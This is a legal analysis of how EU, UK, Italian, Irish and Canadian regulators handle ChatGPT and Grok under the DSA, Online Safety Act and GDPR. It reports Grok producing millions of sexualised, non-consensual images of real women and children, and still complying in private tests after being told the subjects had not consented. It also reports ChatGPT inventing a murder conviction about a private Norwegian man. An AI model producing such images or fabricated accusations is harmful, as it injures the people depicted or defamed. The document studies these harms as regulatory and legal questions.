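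## Platform regulators' cases on ChatGPT and Grok

A takedown request deals with one picture at a time, but Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the largest online services to address risks across the whole service, whether or not anyone complains. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" that their services create, including illegal content, harm to minors and damage to users' mental health, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The European Commission enforces this duty and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In 2026 it took up cases on two generators, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

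### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. The only other services in the category are Google Search, with 364 million, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, according to PPC Land (2026). The companies reported all these figures themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the counting methods.

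OpenAI's figure covers only people who used ChatGPT to search, a company spokesperson confirmed, according to PYMNTS. This group is hard to define because users no longer have to choose a search mode. The software determines when a question needs a live web search, so someone who only wanted to chat can count as a search user. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that about 46 per cent of prompts trigger a search.

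The Commission explained in a single paragraph that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that meets the definition of a search engine. This adopts the stronger half of Lorente and Gardhouse's argument. The Commission did not need their weaker claim that a model's parameters work as an index even when the model does not search. OpenAI did not contest the description, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

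Lorente and Gardhouse had also argued that ChatGPT is partly an online platform, because users can publish custom GPTs. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* suggests a problem with that label, which might have implied that ChatGPT's answers are third-party material that OpenAI merely hosts. The Commission's short explanation does not mention this concern. The risk was smaller than The Next Web's phrase "liability shield" suggests. The label would at most have given OpenAI's lawyers another argument, because OpenAI would still have had to show that a user provided the answers.

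Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine raises a similar problem. Marco Bassini points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the DSA covers only intermediaries, while a chatbot writes most of its own content. The definition of a search engine is broad enough to cover a summary of web pages, but an answer containing a claim that appears on no website is difficult to describe as a search result.

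The designation does not determine who is liable for such a claim. The Commission put Google Search in the same category in 2023, and the Munich court still held Google directly responsible for fabricated statements in its AI Overviews.

### OpenAI's duties from January 2027

OpenAI must comply within four months of notification, by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess its risks and undergo independent audits every year, set up a separate compliance department, open data to approved researchers and publish a register of advertisements.

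Some of these duties fit a chatbot badly. A very large service that recommends content must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling its users. On a social network, that can be a feed sorted by date. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks letting users switch off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could satisfy the rule. Within a single conversation, however, the system will still use personal details the user mentions, such as a job, an illness or a political opinion, because it could hardly hold a conversation otherwise.

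A week before the designation, OpenAI began showing advertisements below ChatGPT's answers in Europe. Advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where their products might be relevant. The advertising register must disclose the main criteria for showing an advertisement to particular groups of people, but Olaizola Rosenblat expects OpenAI to argue that a hint describes a conversation and not a group. If that argument succeeds, outsiders will not be able to see whether a company asked for its advertisements to appear beside conversations about symptoms of an illness.

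OpenAI must also assess risks before it releases any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, observes that generative systems change quickly through model updates and that companies have little guidance on how to assess them. It is unclear whether replacing the model counts as releasing a new function. If it does, OpenAI may have to repeat the assessment several times a year. Otherwise, the largest change a chatbot company can make might go unreviewed until the next annual report.

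Outside researchers will probably find ChatGPT harder to study than a social network. The DSA entitles them to a service's public data, but most conversations with ChatGPT are private. Research on what it tells people will therefore depend on a separate procedure for vetted researchers, which has started slowly. PPC Land reports that the German regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025 and that applicants withdrew six.

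### Whether ordinary conversation is covered

Politico described the designation as too narrow to cover most conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Next Web. On this reading, the DSA applies when a user asks who is running in a local election, but perhaps not when the user then discusses whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objects that its strictest duties would then not cover emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design.

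Families allege those harms in the suits over suicides. In the earlier example of a man who talks to a chatbot for four hours after losing his job, the chatbot might never search the web.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the decision more broadly. They note that it does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The duty to assess risks also extends to a service's "related systems", which they think could include the chat function. Their argument is plausible because the same model writes answers with and without a search. But OpenAI could reply that a conversation without a search is a different service that uses the same model. It could cite Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking and not for its messaging.

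The Commission can ask questions before it settles this, because its powers of investigation also cover "any related system", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). The full text of the decision may give more detail, but The Next Web had not seen it when the Commission announced the designation.

The EU's AI Act does not obviously fill the gap. It requires companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess the systemic risks those models pose. The experts who advised on this concentrated on biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over models, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. A teenager's dependence on a chatbot is not on that list. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complains that the guidance neglects fundamental rights.

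A Commission source said the result might have been different for a chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok (Stieffatre, 2026, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*).

### Grok's images of real people

Grok and the social network X have had the same owner since March 2025. In the last week of December 2025, large numbers of X users began telling Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. Some of the people in the photographs were children. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported on 7 January that Grok was still producing such images of well-known women and of minors.

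Several groups tried to count Grok's sexualised images. AI Forensics, a European research organisation, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed about 65 per cent as sexualised, which would mean roughly 3 million in eleven days. The New York Times examined a slightly shorter period and estimated at least 1.8 million, but it counted only images of women.

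CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images sexualised children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives this as a minimum number of images of child sexual abuse, which is stronger than the evidence allows. The estimate rests on about 100 images in the sample:

20,000 × (23,000 / 4,600,000) = 100

Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 18,500 and 27,500. CCDH's category also included pictures of children in revealing clothing, which are legal in some jurisdictions. Even 18,500 would be a very large number of sexualised images of children in less than two weeks.

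None of these early counts measured consent, and some users asked Grok to alter pictures of themselves or of invented people. Fontana and colleagues tried to measure it, but their later figure of about 3 per cent counts something different from CCDH's 65 per cent, so comparing them does not show how much X had improved.

On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok in public replies, which meant subscribers could continue the abuse. On 14 January, it said that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such requests in countries where the results are illegal. Reuters journalists then tested the private chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok still produced sexualised pictures for 45 of their first 55 requests,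 although its public account had largely stopped producing them.

Governments outside Europe mostly used their existing powers over websites. India's information technology ministry wrote to X on 2 January, gave it 72 hours to report what it had done, and warned that it could lose its safe harbour. According to Indian officials, X then blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. These measures dealt with content that X hosted and did not stop Grok from making new pictures. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks and restored access after X promised better safeguards.

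The Commission ordered X in early January to keep its internal documents about Grok, and opened a formal investigation on 26 January. It had fined X €120 million the previous December over its advertising register and other breaches of the DSA. According to Vergnolle, the Grok investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026.

### One company as generator, host and recommender

Grok made the pictures, X stored and displayed them, and X's recommendation system could show them to people who had not looked for them. The same corporate group performed all these functions, but the law attaches different duties to each.

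| Role | What it did | Main duties under the DSA | Main duties under the UK's Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Grok altered the photograph | Assess and reduce the risks of Grok's functions within X, and report on them before launch | None for making the image, though a service that offers pornography must check ages |
| Host | X stored and displayed the post | Act on notices, and assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Assess the risk of illegal content, reduce users' exposure to it and remove it swiftly |
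| Recommender | X's software chose who saw the post | Assess and reduce the risks of the recommendation system | Take algorithms into account when assessing risks |

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that X may have broken its duty to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, including gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. X may also have broken its duty to send the Commission a special risk report before launching those functions. The Commission does not have to decide whether the user or the company created a picture, a question that takes up much of the argument over Section 230.

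These duties apply to the generator only when it is used through the platform. X has had to assess systemic risks since it was designated a very large platform in 2023. The duties do not apply when a person makes the same picture in the separate Grok app and sends it to friends, because that person is not using X.

Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok. After studying the companies' structure and the three forms in which they offer the chatbot, Vergnolle concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports. The ChatGPT case also depends heavily on what counts as a related system. If the Commission decides that a chatbot under another company's name is a system related to X, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that ChatGPT's own chat function is unrelated to its search.

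X's position as a host depends on who posted the image. If a user saved and re-uploaded one of Grok's images, X was an ordinary host and could keep its safe harbour by removing the image after a complaint. When Grok's own account posted the image, the company had supplied the material itself. The Hamburg court had already held the operator of that account responsible for a false statement the account had posted.

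Separately, the Commission has extended its investigation of X, opened in December 2023, to cover the platform's switch to a recommendation system based on Grok. In that system the model ranks other people's posts and writes nothing, so the older assumption that someone else supplied the material still holds for most of the posts.

### The gap in the UK's Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026. It is examining whether X protected people in the UK from illegal content and kept children away from pornography. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, a reply to a freedom of information request made in January 2026, states that the regulator had issued no contravention notice to X or xAI. CMS's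 *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* states that a provisional decision would probably take a few more months.

Ofcom's investigation concerns the social network and not the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act of 2023 regulates services according to what their users can do. It applies to services where one person can encounter what another has posted, to search services, and to services that publish pornography. In an update on the case, Ofcom explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets all of these conditions:

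- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users
- it does not search several websites or databases to answer
- it cannot generate pornography.

The third condition brings a chatbot like Grok under the Act only for age checks. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for displaying a fake nude image, but said it could not investigate the separate app for creating one. Parliament wrote the Act to address harm that users do to each other online, and a conversation with a chatbot involves only one user.

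The British government responded in February 2026 by bringing into force an offence, in England and Wales, of creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent. The offence applies to the person who types the request. That month the government also announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, which was then before Parliament.

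The second measure would close the gap for Grok's fake nudes, since the company would have to reduce the risk of illegal images even if nobody posted them. It would do less about the conversations in the *Raine* and *Garcia* suits. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England, so a chatbot reply that encouraged it could be illegal content. But a chatbot can also make a lonely user dependent on it over months of messages that are each lawful.

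### Risk assessment compared with liability rules

Duties to assess risk avoid most of the assumptions that make other internet-era rules hard to apply to generative AI. They apply regardless of who wrote the material, and a regulator does not need the address of a particular item or proof that the company knew about it. They also suit a system that fails some of the time, because a company can measure how often its model produces a prohibited image, add a filter and measure again. The test of reasonable and proportionate measures allows for imperfect filters, unlike Minnesota's nudification law.

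The Commission has also shown that it will punish a poor assessment. In May 2026 it fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risk of illegal products, according to PPC Land. The case weakens the objection that these duties only make sense for the spread of posts, because it concerned unsafe goods. But independent sellers had supplied the goods, so the precedent still concerns a company that failed to control what others brought to its service.

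The objection has more force for private conversations. Article 34 covers the "dissemination" of illegal content, and an answer that one person reads is not disseminated in any ordinary sense. Lorente and Gardhouse concede that ChatGPT has no followers or reposts to spread its answers, but argue that it creates a comparable risk because it can produce illegal material on demand and adapt it to the user. Their argument is persuasive about the danger, but it does not show that private answers are "disseminated". The DSA's other risk categories apply more easily, because harm to minors or to a person's mental well-being does not require an audience.

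Grok is therefore an easier test than it appears, because its pictures were public and appeared on a platform that the Commission had already designated. The case may show that risk duties work when a generator publishes on a social network, without showing whether they work for a private chatbot. Reuters' tests suggest that the difference is practical as well as legal, since X cleaned up Grok's public account much more thoroughly than the private chatbot.

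A company also writes its own risk assessment. X could leave Grok out of its reports for years because nobody outside the company decided what they had to include. Vergnolle found that one report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item", and that the reports treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age checks. Internal documents reported by the Washington Post suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. An honest assessment might have prevented much of the harm, but the rules relied on the company causing the harm to assess it.

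Enforcement is slow too. The Commission fined Temu 19 months after opening its case. At the same speed, it would decide the Grok case in August 2027. Fines go to the EU budget, not to the women in the pictures. The DSA lets users of a service claim compensation for damage from a breach, but a woman whose photograph someone else uploaded may not qualify, because she may never have used X.

Smaller generators can avoid these duties, since a nudify website with a million users in the EU is far below the threshold. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new provisions when it has not vigorously enforced the old ones. That criticism is fair for the Commission's handling of X, because existing law could be applied to Grok, but it is less convincing for small websites and separate apps, which the DSA's risk duties do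 not cover.

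## Data protection authorities' cases

The GDPR applies however many users a service has, and one person can invoke it over one false sentence. Its rights of access, rectification and erasure assume that a company keeps records it can find and change. Since 2023, people have used these rights against OpenAI, and regulators have had to work out what a chatbot company can look up, correct or delete.

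### Italy's order and the annulled fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. Its later decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), traces the case to press reports about a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Ten days after the bug, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, objecting among other things that ChatGPT's statements about people were not always accurate.

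On 11 April the Italian data protection authority suspended the ban and gave OpenAI a list of measures to take. One was to give people a way to have false statements about them rectified or, if that was technically impossible, erased. When ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of the month, OpenAI offered erasure but said it could not yet rectify errors, whereas in a database correcting an entry is about as easy as deleting it.

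In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) quotes the authority's finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". The fine also covered failures to inform users properly, check their ages, report the March 2023 data breach, and run a publicity campaign that the authority had ordered. None of these violations concerned false statements about people.

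A Rome court annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026 because another country's authority should have made it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had none when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought its charges, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main EU establishment.

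The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland its files on those it considered continuing. Judge Damiana Colla disagreed. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and held that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. She added that if competence depended on whether a violation was continuing, a court would have to examine the merits to determine which authority could decide them.

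She did not need to consider OpenAI's other objections. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), subtitled "One Fine, Zero Survivors", reports that no other European authority had published a final decision on violations linked to ChatGPT's launch.

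### A wrong birth date and an invented murder

The Austrian privacy group noyb has brought two complaints directly about accuracy. The first, from April 2024, was that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. It also did not disclose what data it held about him or where it came from.

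A wrong birthday does little harm, so this complaint tests the right to rectification separately from any question of harm. Schrems did not have to show damage or fault, though a libel claimant might have to. CPO Magazine describes a similar Polish complaint from August 2023 about a biography that ChatGPT had written of the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik. He found many errors in it, which OpenAI also refused to correct.

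The second noyb complaint is far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to noyb (2025), nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons, and the age gap between the two supposed victims was close to the real one. Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a standard reply.

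He asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate answers about him. He also asked for a temporary restriction on processing his data, with notice to everyone who had received the output, and suggested a fine. Deleting the output is the easiest request to carry out, because the saved conversation has a permanent link.

noyb tried to keep the case out of Ireland. It argued that the American company controlled the model and that the Dublin office, where it found 22 employees on LinkedIn, mostly did sales work. This did not succeed. noyb's record of the case shows the Irish Data Protection Commission as lead authority by June 2025 and the complaint still pending in late November 2026. The birth-date complaint took a similar route: noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian authority attempted conciliation, then decided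 that the case was not for it alone, and that an Irish complaints unit had it by January 2025. It was still pending late that year.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has put much of its effort into advising companies before they launch products. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this work as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. This advice may prevent some errors in new products, but it does not decide Schrems's or Holmen's case.

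Holmen's case also raises a question that a database operator would never face: whether a made-up statement about him is his personal data. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), think it depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. Holmen should succeed on that test, because the answer read like a summary of news reports. If a user had asked for a crime novel with a villain of the same name, the output would appear fictional.

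### Findings in Canada

The most detailed findings on these rights come from Canada, where the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated ChatGPT together. Their *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI retired during the investigation.

The investigators found that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without measuring how accurate its statements about people were. They cited OpenAI's tests on other subjects, in which 20 to 50 per cent of answers were wrong, depending on the model and topic. OpenAI had designed those tests to provoke errors, so they probably overstate the error rate for ordinary questions. When the investigators tested ChatGPT themselves, it wrongly said that an academic had taken part in a research project and repeated the claim when they asked it to check.

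All four offices concluded that OpenAI had not given people adequate means to see, correct or delete their data, but they disagreed about whether its later changes were enough. The federal office considered the matter conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta did not, because their statutes require consent and OpenAI cannot obtain it from everyone whose data it scraped from the web. Quebec accepted the new arrangements for individual rights but left its objections on consent and retention open, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

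Because the federal office relied heavily on what OpenAI told it about the new measures, its finding is better evidence of what a regulator will accept than that the measures work. The measures include software that masks names, telephone numbers and other personal details in training data. OpenAI must send quarterly reports until it has met its remaining commitments.

### Whether a model contains personal data

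European authorities first have to decide whether the rights apply to the model itself. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection commissioner published a discussion paper arguing that they do not, because a language model stores only mathematical relationships between tokens, not personal data. A fragment of a word does not single anyone out, unlike an IP address, which can count as personal data because it singles out a user's connection. The commissioner accepted that models sometimes reproduce training data but did not think this proved storage, and regarded attacks designed to extract personal data as generally too laborious to count.

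This argument does not account well for the relationships between tokens. A single token reveals nothing about a person, but a model that reliably completes a politician's name with the right date of birth has retained the link between the two in some form. The Munich court in *GEMA v. OpenAI* rejected a similar defence for song lyrics. For a well-known person, one question may be enough to extract the data.

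The EDPB took a different approach in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two probabilities are insignificant: that someone could extract the data of people in the training set directly from the model, and that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Data protection authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They decide case by case, and the company needs documents to support a claim of anonymity.

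The two answers have very different consequences:

- **Access.** If Hamburg is right, a person can ask about the training data, prompts and answers, but not the parameters. If the model is not anonymous, the right covers the model too, although the company may be able to satisfy it only by asking the model questions.
- **Correction.** On Hamburg's view the company has to deal with the false answer and can leave the parameters alone. On the Board's view the person can also object to inaccurate data that the model has retained.
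- **Erasure.** Hamburg would let a business keep using a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully. The Board would let authorities order the deletion of part of the training data or, where that is impossible and the step is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model.

The Board's approach fits the extraction experiments better, because what a model has memorised is a factual question and the answer varies between models. But an ordinary person would find the test difficult to use. A model may contain a prime minister's biography and nothing recoverable about a dentist, but the dentist cannot find out which of her details, if any, a determined attacker could obtain.

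Neither approach deals fully with fabricated statements. The Board's test concerns training data. Holmen's home town may have been in ChatGPT's training data, but the fabricated murders presumably were not, so nobody could extract them in the ordinary sense. However, Hamburg and the Board agree that the GDPR applies to a chatbot's answers about real people whether or not the model is anonymous, and this helps Holmen.

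### One request at four layers

Jane Roe, the accountant from the earlier example, lives in the EU. A chatbot has said that she stole from her employer. She asks the provider for access to her data, then for correction, and finally for erasure. Suppose the provider follows the practice OpenAI described to the Canadian investigators and also takes some further steps that are technically possible.

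| Layer | Access | Correction | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search for her email address or telephone number | Mask or change the passage, for future models only | Leave the passage out of future training |
| Model | Ask it about her and report the answers | Fine-tune it, with no guarantee | Retrain, or suppress the information by unlearning |
| Retrieved documents | List the pages the system used | Use a newer page, or refer her to the publisher | Stop using the page in answers about her |
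| Output | Supply conversations from her own account | Block the false statement | Delete saved answers and block new ones |

**Access.** OpenAI told the investigators that its training data has no index of people, so each search needs custom software. It searches for identifiers it can verify, such as an email address. If Roe can give only a common name, OpenAI will tell her only whether the name appears, because a passage about "Jane Roe" may concern someone else. Article 11 of the GDPR partly allows for this. It suspends the rights of access, correction and erasure when a company can show that it cannot identify the person, unless she supplies information that lets it do so.

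Roe might not learn why the chatbot called her a thief even from a perfect search of the training data, because no passage there contains the theft if the model made it up. She would learn more from the documents the system retrieved, which the provider can list if it keeps a record of them.

Other users may have received the same accusation. Their saved conversations are ordinary records with dates and accounts, so the old rules are technically easy to apply to them. But giving Roe those conversations would expose what strangers had asked. The provider could instead tell her how many contained the accusation and send the users a correction, much as Article 19 requires when a company has passed on inaccurate data. Granting Holmen's request to notify recipients would require something similar.

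When a person asks OpenAI to correct a false statement about them, OpenAI first checks whether the model repeats it. If it does, OpenAI may try fine-tuning. If that fails, OpenAI adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist, and filters stop ChatGPT from answering questions about that person. The investigators accepted that it may be "almost impossible" to guarantee that a known error never returns.

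More recently, OpenAI has begun to use web search for such requests. When someone asks about a person who has requested a correction, OpenAI can nudge the model to look up current pages and answer from them. This should help Roe if the model made up the theft. It may not help if the model confused her with a thief of the same name, since the search could find the article about the thief again. That kind of error affected the Munich publishers even though the system was already retrieving pages.

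**Erasure.** Roe may want the chatbot to have nothing about her. OpenAI says it cannot remove one person's influence from a trained model, so it blocks her details in answers and filters them from later training runs. The federal office accepted that OpenAI may archive future datasets for scientific purposes once it stops training on them, but only if it collected the data lawfully and people's rights still apply to it.

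The remedy from *Google Spain* still works quite well for the retrieved pages, because the provider can stop using a particular page when someone asks about Roe and leave the page online. When an answer comes from the model's parameters, erasure means adding a filter, and a filter that blocked Roe's name would also hide her accountancy practice from potential clients.

OpenAI blocks or corrects information only when it can verify that the information is about the person asking, and it gave the investigators no figures on how often it can. Roe might therefore find it harder to get information blocked or corrected than someone with a rare name, even though a common name makes confusion with another person more likely.

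### Filters, warnings and web search as a reply

AI companies can argue that Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires only "every reasonable step", and that accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing. If nobody can rewrite a single fact in a model, then a filter, a clear warning and a search for current sources may be all that is reasonable. These measures affect what readers see, which is what matters to the person harmed.

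Canada's federal office largely accepted this. Although it had earlier criticised the gaps, it found that web search and OpenAI's other measures now give people an adequate way to correct and delete their data. The Canadian statutes also do not require every answer to be correct. A wedding speech needs less accuracy than a check on a job applicant, but OpenAI allows its service to support employment decisions as long as a person reviews them.

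Web search is the strongest part of the reply. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT no longer produces the murder story about Holmen when it uses search. OpenAI reports that in one test asking for biographies of notable people, its GPT-5-Thinking model had a hallucination rate of 3.7 per cent without web access and 1.0 per cent with it. On a different set of questions about people, several other OpenAI models without web access had averaged 41 per cent accuracy.

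But notable people have reliable pages to retrieve. Holmen had no public profile before the complaint, so these figures are weak evidence about someone in his position. Search also creates a privacy problem. The Canadian investigators found that GPT-4 with browsing disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 did in answer to the same questions. ChatGPT also does not search every time, so the model can still answer from its parameters.

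Filters have become more precise. In 2024 OpenAI said it could not block Schrems's wrong birthday without blocking everything about him. By 2026 it had told the Canadian offices that it could block one detail about a public figure and leave the rest. If that works, it resolves much of the complaint about Schrems, though blocking the date does not correct it. OpenAI described the feature as a tool for public figures, and it is unclear from the Canadian report whether people like Holmen can use it.

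Warnings are the weakest measure. The Canadian investigators found that ChatGPT's notice that it "can make mistakes" appeared in small grey type below the box where users write. A more prominent notice would make readers more careful, but the false statement would remain. In a 2024 report, an EDPB task force on ChatGPT took the preliminary view that such information is useful but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy, since users are likely to take statements about people as fact. noyb goes further and treats OpenAI's disclaimer as an admission that the company cannot comply.

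### A host as controller in *Russmedia*

A company whose chatbot writes about people can hardly avoid data protection law by calling itself a host, and since the *Russmedia* decision in December 2025, some actual hosts cannot avoid it either. The case began with an advertisement much like the one that led to *Zeran*. In August 2018 an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian classified advertising site that presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

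Russmedia had met its obligations as a host under notice-and-takedown. Advocate General Szpunar advised the CJEU that the company could keep its safe harbour and did not have to check advertisements in advance. The Grand Chamber disagreed, holding on 2 December 2025 that Russmedia was a joint controller with the advertiser because it published the advertisements for its own commercial purposes. Russmedia's terms reserved the right to copy, alter and pass on what users posted.

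The Court held that such a site must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, before publishing them. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the person described has given explicit consent or another exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. The e-commerce directive's safe harbour did not exempt the site from these duties, because the directive leaves data protection to other legislation. The DSA, which now contains the safe harbour, does the same, so the site's duties are probably unchanged.

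After *Russmedia*, a host can no longer wait for a complaint before checking for this kind of content. The Court denied that it was imposing general monitoring, but a site cannot find the sensitive advertisements without examining the others. Advertisers may also lose their anonymity. It is unclear how far the ruling extends. Many social networks reserve similar rights over users' posts, but checking the identity of everyone who mentions another person's illness would be a much larger task than checking advertisers.

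The Court treated the false claim about the woman as sensitive personal data even though it was untrue, which supports Holmen on the question that Meyerdierks and Jansen raise. The ruling also suggests that the GDPR requires more than a takedown procedure. If a host must check what strangers submit, a company whose own model writes the text has a weaker excuse for waiting until someone complains.

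But the Court's checks would fit chatbots poorly. A chatbot that needed explicit consent for every sensitive fact could not discuss a chancellor's party membership unless an exception applied, such as the one for data that people have obviously made public themselves. Accusations of crime come under a separate GDPR provision, so the duty to check in advance would not directly cover the accusation that Holmen committed murders.

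### The Digital Omnibus

In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for one company merely because another could identify the individual. The member states chose to keep the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A company that runs someone else's model therefore gets no new argument that the model is anonymous in its hands.

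The Commission also wanted to make training easier. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains two proposed changes, both of which it supports. A new Article 88c would let companies rely on their legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for sensitive data that turns up incidentally in training. Under the Commission's draft, a company that found such data would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to keep the data out of the system's output and away from third parties, so EU law would openly accept an output filter as a substitute for erasing sensitive data.

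The EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would let companies with a legitimate interest train AI on personal data under the GDPR's existing Article 6, and would keep the right to object. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White notes that the position also allows sensitive data in training, subject to new safeguards.

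These changes would help a company accused of having no legal basis for training, as in the Garante's case. They would help little against complaints like those of Schrems and Holmen, because the duty of accuracy would remain and a lawfully trained model can still produce a false birth date or a false claim of murder.

The European Parliament has not settled its position, so negotiations with the member states cannot begin. According to *Digital Omnibus*, an early December account by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, Parliament had expected to settle it in February 2027, but its own talks have paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, is split.
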